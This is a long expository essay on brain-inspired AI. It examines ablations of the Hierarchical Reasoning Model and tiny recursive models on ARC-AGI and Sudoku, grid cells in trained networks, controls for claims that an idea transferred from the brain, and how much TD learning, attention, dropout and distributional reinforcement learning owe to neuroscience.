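ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI contest, tested HRM on puzzles it keeps hidden. HRM solved 32% in ARC-AGI-1 and 2% in ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the drop from the public puzzles was larger than usual but much smaller than overfitting would have caused. The team then changed one part of the system at a time:

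| Change | Result on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| A plain transformer with equal parameters replaces both modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Up to two rounds of the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Training only on examples from the 400 test puzzles | 31%, against 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |
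| 30 altered copies instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The plain transformer did much better here than in the original comparison because it kept the rest of HRM's system, including the outer loop. It matched HRM with one round. HRM did better than the transformer with more rounds, though the gap narrowed again as the number of rounds rose. ARC Prize hadn't tuned the transformer, and HRM used more computation, so even the remaining gap may not be due to the hierarchy.

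Repeated refinement mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds of refinement but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model limited to one round throughout. HRM also trains on altered copies of each puzzle, made by rotating, flipping or recolouring it, and at test time it takes a vote over its answers to different copies. The copies helped more in training than at test time.

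ARC Prize also found that HRM isn't given a puzzle's examples while solving it. It receives only the new grid and an identification code, and must have learned during training which rule goes with that code. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose examples weren't in its training data. Inferring the rule from examples is the main difficulty of ARC-AGI, and HRM does most of this during training. The planner and its fast assistant only apply what training has stored in the weights.

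Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow module and increased the fast module from four layers to eight. The resulting network performed about as well as HRM, or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. HRM may resemble the mouse cortex, but this network matched its performance without that resemblance.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

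Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that HRM's biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts were helping. She gave a simpler reason for having two states, one that doesn't involve the brain. Decoding $z_H$ gives the current answer, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid, while $z_L$ works like notes on how to improve it.

Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. It updates the notes six times, updates the answer once, and repeats. With 7 million parameters, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ablations used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles:

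| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with a separate network for each state | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for passing back errors | 56.5% |

The shortcut was the most harmful of these changes, lowering the score by 31 points. HRM's designers had adopted it partly because a brain probably can't store its past activity, although a computer can store it, at least for a network this small.

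TRM dropped the biological rationale but not the whole mechanism, because it still updates one state six times as often as the other. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, tested whether that difference in speed matters. Their network has one state, $s$, and one update rule:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(s, x),$$

where $f$ is the network and each part of the state has its own rate $a$, between 1 and 1/49. A part with a rate of 1 keeps only the latest output. After the 21 updates in a round, a part with a rate of 1/49 still keeps about 65% of its starting value, compared with 4% for a part with a rate of 1/7. The network reads its answer from the slower half.

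This version solved 91.2% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 81.9% when every rate was 1/7 and 55.0% when every rate was 1. So two of HRM's ideas, slow updates and a range of speeds, seem useful, although separate planning and working modules aren't needed. These two ideas could also have come from engineering, where recurrent networks with several speeds, such as the Clockwork RNN of 2014, existed long before HRM.

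### Later evidence for the hierarchy

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest HRM's developers have come to a reply. They trained a version of HRM with a billion parameters as a language model and compared it with other designs at equal training compute. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, it scored 82.2%, compared with 76.2% for a transformer that loops without a hierarchy and 77.0% for an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters.

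This is better evidence for the hierarchy than the original paper gave. However, *HRM-Text* also used unusual training, in which the model reads whole instructions at once and learns to predict only the responses. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this training raised an ordinary transformer's score from 40.6% to 53.2%, and switching to HRM raised it to 60.7%. The brain-inspired part therefore helped, but less than the change in training did.

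*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) also reported a large advantage for two speeds in language modelling. A flat loop with about the same number of parameters (1.2 billion) got stuck at a loss of about 7.6 in each of five runs. That loss is equivalent to guessing among about 2,000 equally likely tokens, so the flat network had barely learned the task. The looped transformer in *HRM-Text* learned well, so Han's flat loop may have failed because of how it was set up rather than because it lacked a hierarchy.

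Separate modules have no consistent advantage on puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and shared modules with the same number of parameters. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, and the two were nearly equal on arithmetic.

These small networks have continued to improve on the public ARC-AGI puzzles. Glass and colleagues' network scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Shakhvalieva and colleagues reached 59.5% and 11.7% with 13.6 million parameters. Large general-purpose models score much higher, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026. HRM and its successors are now interesting mainly for how well they perform with few parameters.

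Researchers have since turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, where it is also easy to credit the wrong part of a system. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the test software had been discarding the model's earlier reasoning and cutting off the oldest part of its history. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing long histories greatly improved the scores without any change to the model.

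### Grid cells in trained networks

A grid cell fires at regularly spaced places that form a hexagonal pattern. Groups of grid cells have different spacings, which makes them useful for working out a direct route. Suppose one group's firing pattern repeats every 3 metres along a corridor and another's repeats every 4. An animal at 1 metre is at position 1 in both cycles. A goal at 10 metres is at position 1 in the 3-metre cycle and position 2 in the 4-metre cycle. The differences are 0 and 1, and the only distance below 12 metres that fits both is 9. The animal can therefore find a distance much longer than either spacing.

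The analysis in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) closely follows Marr's levels. It states the problem of finding the direction and distance to a goal, gives an algorithm for it, and proposes several networks of neurons that could run the algorithm.

In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported that a network could develop such cells without anyone designing them. They trained it on path integration, which means keeping track of position from one's own speed and turns. The network learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire in one part of the room, and of head-direction cells, which signal the direction of the head. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to fire in grid-like patterns.

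Banino and colleagues then built this network into an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. When doors opened, the agent took shortcuts it had never used before, while comparison agents without the grid network took such shortcuts much less often. Silencing the most grid-like units hurt the agent's navigation more than silencing the same number of other units. This shows that the trained agent relied on those units, but an agent trained without them might have learned another method.

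Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) questioned whether path integration leads to grid cells. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, they trained thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned to keep track of position, but few developed grid-like units. These units appeared only when the simulated place cells used as targets had a surround of a suitable width. A surround is a ring just outside the cell's favoured place where its activity falls below its usual level. Its width also set the spacing of the grid. Real place cells don't generally have such surrounds, so the modellers' choice of target had largely produced the result.

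Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They had already published a theory of which targets produce grids, and argued that it explained the failures as well as the successes. Place cells with surrounds favour patterns with one particular spacing. If activity also can't be negative, the best such pattern combines three waves:

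$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \cos(\mathbf{k}_1\!\cdot\mathbf{x}) + \cos(\mathbf{k}_2\!\cdot\mathbf{x}) + \cos(\mathbf{k}_3\!\cdot\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the position and the three wave directions are 60 degrees apart. The peaks of this sum form a hexagonal pattern.

The reply explains well when the networks develop grids, but it doesn't remove the main problem for Banino and colleagues' interpretation, because the theory requires a particular target as well as the task of path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of these theories, separates the effects of the two. Requiring an efficient code for position is enough to produce hexagonal grids, but they point in different directions. Adding path integration lines them up. Their alignment is therefore better evidence of path integration than their hexagonal shape is.

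*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) found grid-like activity even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. Conversely, the reinforcement learning agents in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* learned to head directly for a goal with a general-purpose recurrent network, without separate training to track position.

Removing grid-like units doesn't always harm performance. In 2023, Vemund Schøyen and colleagues pruned units from a network trained on path integration. Removing the units that looked most like grid cells had little effect, while removing others that fired in bands severely impaired the network's ability to track position. An engineer who copied only the hexagonal pattern from that network would have missed the units that mattered more for this task.

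### Controls for a claim of transfer

The table lists six controls, the mistake that each one prevents, and the level of the claim that it tests.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parameters and compute | The borrowed procedure is better, when the system only did more work | Algorithmic, or implementation for a claim about speed or energy |
| Equal tuning | The borrowed procedure is better, when its rival had poor settings | Algorithmic |
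| A non-biological rival | Only the brain's method gives the benefit | Algorithmic |
| Removal of the borrowed part | The part helps because it is present in a successful system | Algorithmic for a step or representation, implementation for a physical detail |
| Several tasks | The idea is useful in general, when it suits one kind of problem | Computational |
| Several random seeds | The design caused a result that was due to luck | Algorithmic, since it tests what the learning procedure reliably produces |

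Models with the same number of parameters can use different amounts of compute, because a loop uses the same weights many times. In *HRM-Text*, for example, TRM did slightly better than HRM on most tests when both had 0.6 billion parameters, but it used about twice as much training compute. A version of HRM with 1 billion parameters used about the same compute as TRM and scored 84.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with TRM's 78.5%. A comparison should therefore report both parameter count and compute, and preferably match each in a separate experiment.

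Tuning can matter more than the idea under test. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's original training on mazes used rotated and reflected copies whose labels no longer followed the same rule for choosing between equally short paths. Correcting this raised TRM's best accuracy from the published 85.3% to 94.5%, about the same as their own network's 94.2%. If they had relied on the published figure, they would have credited their design with a gain of 9 points. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that processing each training batch of 8,192 examples in four parts instead of all at once, with nothing else changed, cut accuracy on unfamiliar Game of Life patterns from 63.2% to 37.7%.

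A good non-biological control keeps everything except the feature that is supposed to come from the brain. The control for VOneNet used filters with sizes drawn from a uniform distribution, and the control for dendritic networks used random connections that were equally sparse. If the control performs as well, the network may still benefit from solving the same problem as the brain, but the gain shouldn't be attributed to the brain's particular procedure.

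Researchers can remove part of a network before or after training. DQN's developers trained new networks without replay, which tests whether learning benefits from it. To test whether a trained network used particular units, Banino and colleagues silenced them. A claim that a borrowed idea improves a design needs the retraining test, because a trained network can depend heavily on a part even if a network trained without it would perform just as well. When silencing units, it also helps to silence an equal number of other units for comparison, since almost any damage can reduce performance.

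Testing a change on several tasks can reverse a conclusion drawn from one, and can help show which problems each design suits. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention in TRM with a simpler way of mixing information across the grid. This raised the score on Sudoku from 74.7% to 87.4% but lowered it on mazes from 85.3% to zero. She thought the simpler version suited small grids and had too much capacity for large ones.

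Random seeds set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Glass and colleagues trained TRM on mazes with two seeds, and it reached a final accuracy of 72.1% with one and 93.8% with the other. Their own network scored 94.3% and 92.2%, so a comparison using only the first seed would show a gain of 22 points, and one using only the second would show a small loss. For grid cells, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) found grid-like units with every seed, but one change to the model cut the number in its main group from 58 to 3. Running several seeds can show that a result is reliable for one design, but researchers also need to change the design to learn how far the result extends.

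Small test sets are another source of luck. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public test puzzles, so each is worth 0.83 points. Glass and colleagues' lead of 0.5 points over TRM is less than one puzzle.

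## How much deep learning has taken from neuroscience

HRM's developers gave the cortex more credit for the model's performance than later tests could confirm. Researchers also dispute how much credit neuroscience deserves for deep learning as a whole, and the field's history is some guide to how often ideas from the brain prove useful.

Hassabis and colleagues argue that deep learning has taken a great deal from neuroscience. They start in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons could compute logical functions. Donald Hebb and Frank Rosenblatt then proposed ways for such networks to learn. Hassabis and colleagues also credit neuroscience with contributing to convolution, learning from reward, attention, dropout and experience replay. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*,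 call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. The paper's 27 authors include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the engineering of deep learning themselves. But they also admit that the guidance AI gets from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings.

Gershman reviewed much of the same history and concluded that AI researchers were "loosely inspired by the brain", but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

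Some of this disagreement is about what the word "neuroscience" covers. Hassabis and colleagues define it to include psychology, so they count an idea that came from watching rats press levers. Gershman asks separately what the biology contributed, and often finds very little.

Hardly anyone disputes deep learning's oldest borrowing from neuroscience, the idea of a network of simple units that learns by changing the strengths of its connections. *NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, calls this idea "absolutely central to modern AI". But it fits almost every network ever built, so more specific ideas are a better test of the two positions.

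### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. The Q-learning in DQN is one version. The basic rule is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right],$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward expected from situation $s$ onwards, $r$ is the reward received on the way to the next situation $s'$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount. The quantity in brackets is the TD error. It is positive when things look better than they did a step earlier.

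Suppose a rat sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets food worth 1. The values of the light and the tone both start at 0, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Trial | Error for the light | Error for the tone | New value of the light | New value of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
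| 4 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On the first trial only the tone gains value, because the light leads to a tone that doesn't yet predict anything. On the second trial the tone has a value of 0.5, so the light that leads to it gains value too. Over further trials, both values approach 1.

The rule also explains second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a cue that never comes with food. If the tone is already worth 1 and the light then comes before the tone without food, the light's error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and its value rises to 0.5.

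Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were trying to explain experiments like these. Their 1981 model of conditioning already learned from changes over time, but the changes were in the sum of the prediction and the food. Food that lasts for one step then produces a change of +1 when it starts and −1 when it stops. A cue that is still fresh in the animal's memory at both moments is strengthened by the first change and weakened by the second. The later rule counts the food once, when it arrives, and takes differences only between predictions.

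That correction follows from deciding exactly what $V$ should predict. If it is the discounted sum of all future rewards, then

$$V_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = r_{t+1} + \gamma V_{t+1},$$

and the TD error is the gap between the two sides. Sutton published the general method in 1988, and he and Barto applied it to conditioning in a chapter of 1990. Gershman points out that the 1981 and 1990 publications relied on largely the same animal data. If the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, he argues, Sutton and Barto would probably have had it in 1981. What happened in between was a slow clarification of the problem.

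Gershman seems right about the missing step, which came from work at the computational level. 

Animal research still supplied a specific part of the rule, the idea that a predictor of reward can itself act as a reward, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. But engineers could reach the same idea without studying animals. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of later positions, apparently following Claude Shannon's work on computer chess.

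Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, fairly credit psychologists' theories of animal learning with the original idea of reinforcement learning, and machine learning researchers with developing it. Zador and colleagues claim that recordings of neural activity also directly inspired reinforcement learning, but this is harder to support because most of the relevant biology came later.

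### Attention

Attention in a transformer does a different job from attention in a brain. A primate can't process everything in view in full detail, so it has to select. In 1985, Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone recorded from neurons in monkeys' visual cortex while two objects lay inside a neuron's receptive field. The neuron responded largely as if only the object the monkey was attending to were there.

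A transformer doesn't have to ignore anything, because its weighted average can include every token it has access to. In the FlashAttention example, the average was 27, while selecting the token with the highest weight would have given 30. Attention reduces how much a primate has to process, but it makes up a large part of a transformer's computation, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length.

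Some engineers copied visual attention from primates. Hassabis and colleagues describe networks that take a series of glimpses of an image and choose where to look next. These networks worked well on cluttered images, and the computation they needed grew only slowly with the size of the image. But the attention in language models came from machine translation.

In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio were working on translation networks that squeezed each sentence, however long, into a single list of numbers. They let the network look back at the original words, with a learned weight for each. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that he was partly inspired by school translation exercises, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of their paper. *Attention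 Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, kept the weighted lookup but dropped the recurrent network around it to speed up training and shorten the paths between distant words.

Zador and colleagues' phrase "loosely inspired" is about right for neuroscience's influence on deep learning. Eye movements are behaviour, but Bahdanau could notice his own without any help from neuroscience.

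Hassabis and colleagues also trace the lookup to content-addressable memory, which finds an item from part of its content. They say John Hopfield's 1982 network brought this kind of memory into AI from neuroscience. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a transformer's attention step is mathematically equivalent to one update of a modernized Hopfield network. They found this equivalence three years after the transformer was introduced, so it isn't evidence of how anyone arrived at the design.

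### Dropout

Dropout helps stop a network from memorizing its training examples. For each example, training switches off a random set of units, typically half of those in the hidden layers, so no unit can depend on particular other units being active. After training, all the units stay on and their outgoing weights are halved, which keeps the total input to the next layer about the same. In the first tests on handwritten digits, dropout cut a standard network's mistakes from about 160 in 10,000 to about 130. Dropping a fifth of the pixels as well cut them to about 110.

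Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, which randomly removes units from a network, in 2012. In their papers, they wrote that it stops units from depending too much on one another and averages the answers of many networks with little computation. They compared it with sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that only work together. Hinton has also said that he got the idea at his bank, where the tellers kept changing. He guessed that moving them around made it harder for employees to conspire against the bank, and thought that randomly removing units might prevent conspiracies in a network. Hassabis and colleagues instead write that the randomness of real neurons motivated dropout, and the *NeuroAI* essay says the same.

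Hinton connected dropout with noisy neurons in a 2012 talk, *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning*, but he used dropout to reason about the brain. He suggested that if a network learns better when its units are unreliable, cortical neurons may benefit from sending imprecise signals. He may also have had noisy neurons in mind earlier, since he had spent decades thinking about how the brain learns. But the resemblance is limited, because dropout normally stops when training ends, while neurons are always noisy.

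### When engineers and the brain agree

Gershman suggests looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, he considers this a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. The clue is most useful when existing tests can't separate the candidate algorithms. He also says that a match with the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, and warns against reducing the brain to a single score for designers to maximize.

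A match with the brain is weaker evidence that an idea is good if poor ideas often match too. Suppose one idea in ten is worth pursuing, and neuroscientists find a match for 60% of the good ideas and 20% of the poor ones. Out of 100 ideas, 6 good ones and 18 poor ones match, so a match raises the chance that an idea is good from 10% to 25%. If neuroscientists search until they find a match for 40% of the poor ideas, and still match 60% of the good ones, the chance rises only to 14%.

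The best-known match is between dopamine and the TD error. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the TD error with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when a monkey got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment the juice was due. The TD error follows the same pattern. If the cue has a fully learned value of 1, the error is +1 when the cue appears unexpectedly, 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice comes, and 0 − 1 = −1 when it doesn't.

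Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats received a reward they already expected. The rats then learned about an extra cue that they would normally have ignored, which should happen if dopamine acts as an error signal. But this interpretation isn't settled. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine release better fits a different algorithm, which works backwards from a reward to its likely causes.

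### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average reward. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind changed DQN to predict a probability for each of 51 levels of future reward. Across 57 Atari games, the median score was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for the original DQN.

A group of simple predictors can also learn about a distribution of rewards if some adjust more when the reward is higher than predicted and others adjust more when it is lower. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Each predictor changes its prediction by a fraction of its error, and the fraction depends on whether the error is positive or negative.

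| Predictor | Fraction after a good surprise | Fraction after a bad surprise | Settles around | Error if the reward is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.5 | +3.5 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0.04 | 5 | +1 |
| Optimistic | 0.06 | 0.02 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

The optimistic predictor settles at 7.5 because the two pulls balance there (0.06 × 2.5 = 0.02 × 7.5). A reward of 6 is then higher than two of the predictions and lower than the third.

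In 2020, Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this pattern in dopamine neurons that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had recorded in mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without knowing which to expect. The amount at which a neuron's response switched from a dip to a burst varied between neurons, so the same amount could excite some and inhibit others. If all dopamine neurons signalled the same error, they should all switch at about the same amount. Neurons with higher switching points also tended to respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts. Dabney and colleagues could use these two properties to approximate the actual distribution of rewards fairly well.

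In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Some neurons responded to the 50% smell almost as they did to the 90% one, and others almost as they did to the 10% one.

This is a stronger match than most, because the algorithm led to an unusual prediction and its inventors hadn't based the algorithm on dopamine recordings. In 2025, Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues added evidence from the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Two types of neuron there seemed to represent the upper and lower parts of the distribution.

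The result's use to engineers is less clear. The algorithm had already worked well on Atari three years earlier, and it may help machines for a different reason than it helps brains. Clare Lyle, Bellemare and Pablo Samuel Castro showed in 2019 that in some simple settings without deep networks, learning the distribution leads to the same behaviour as learning the average. The gain on Atari may therefore come from how predicting a distribution trains a deep network's internal representations. An animal might instead use the distribution to avoid risks.

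### Citations and recent opinion

Citation studies offer a broader view than individual cases. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analysed publications from 1950 onwards and found that modern AI research cites mathematics and computer science most strongly. A summary of the same work, *evolution of AI*, describes a diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science.

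Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed the links between the two fields in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) and judged them real and gaining momentum, but narrow. He found that neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks the actual machinery of recent AI owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience. This partly supports Gershman on the direction of influence, although a tool for analysing recordings is not a theory of what the brain does. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) also finds that AI-related papers have had limited reach across neuroscience topics.

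Two replies to Duarte appear on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page. One argues that citations may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, and that we can also trace it by following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other argues that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers is substantial in absolute terms. Following people is a good suggestion, because engineers stop citing an idea once it is in the textbooks. Someone who uses convolution today, for example, has no reason to cite Hubel and Wiesel. But citations can also overstate the influence, because an author can add a sentence about the brain to a method that came from somewhere else.

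Opinion is more favourable about what neuroscience may contribute to AI in future than about what it has contributed recently. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who has worked at Google and Meta, suggests that neuroscience may still help AI in the long term, although the help may go the other way in the short term. Companies also still cite the brain when they present new designs, as Google did with Nested Learning and Sapient with HRM.

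Etter writes that most breakthroughs in AI were "somewhat inspired" by the brain, but also mentions a long history of failed attempts. Nobody has a list of those attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Etter suggests that the failures often reflect gaps in our understanding of the brain. That may be true, but it is hard to test because it could be said of any failure.

### What moved at each level

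The table sorts the main cases by what came from the study of brains or behaviour.

| Case | What came from brains or behaviour | Level | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic neural networks | Simple units with connections that change | Algorithmic | Training by backpropagation |
| Convolution | Layers of local feature detectors | Algorithmic | Identical weights at every position |
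| TD learning | The problem of predicting reward, and secondary reinforcement | Computational and algorithmic | An exact definition of what to predict |
| Weight protection | Making important connections harder to change | Algorithmic | The measure of importance |
| Attention in transformers | At most, the idea of looking at what is relevant | Computational | The weighted lookup |
| Experience replay | A reason to take an existing method seriously | None | The method |
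| Dropout | Little that its inventors mentioned | None | The method |
| Distributional learning | Support after the fact | None | The method |

None of the ideas in the table transferred at the implementation level. Weight protection is the only one that began with a recent and detailed biological finding, and it is one of the least used. The ideas that spread most widely were simple enough to state in a sentence, and engineers then changed them freely.

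### Sutton's argument

Sutton, who had drawn heavily on animal learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess and Go, programs based on large-scale search and learning overtook those based on expert understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook rules about words and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks made it unnecessary to search for edges or other hand-designed features. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

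This is a serious objection to copying what a brain knows. Marr and Poggio built a continuity rule into their stereo network, but a trained network could learn both the rule and its exceptions.

Sutton's essay is a weaker objection to copying how a brain learns, because architectures and learning rules can be general methods. TD learning, for example, works for both backgammon and Atari games without containing any knowledge of either. Sutton also accepts convolution as one of the few ideas built into modern vision networks.

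Even a borrowed architecture can become unnecessary, since vision transformers with enough data can do without most local wiring. An engineer can check for this by testing a borrowed idea at several network sizes and amounts of data. If its advantage shrinks steadily as both grow, the idea probably supplies something that a larger system would learn, though it may still be worth using where data or computing power is scarce.
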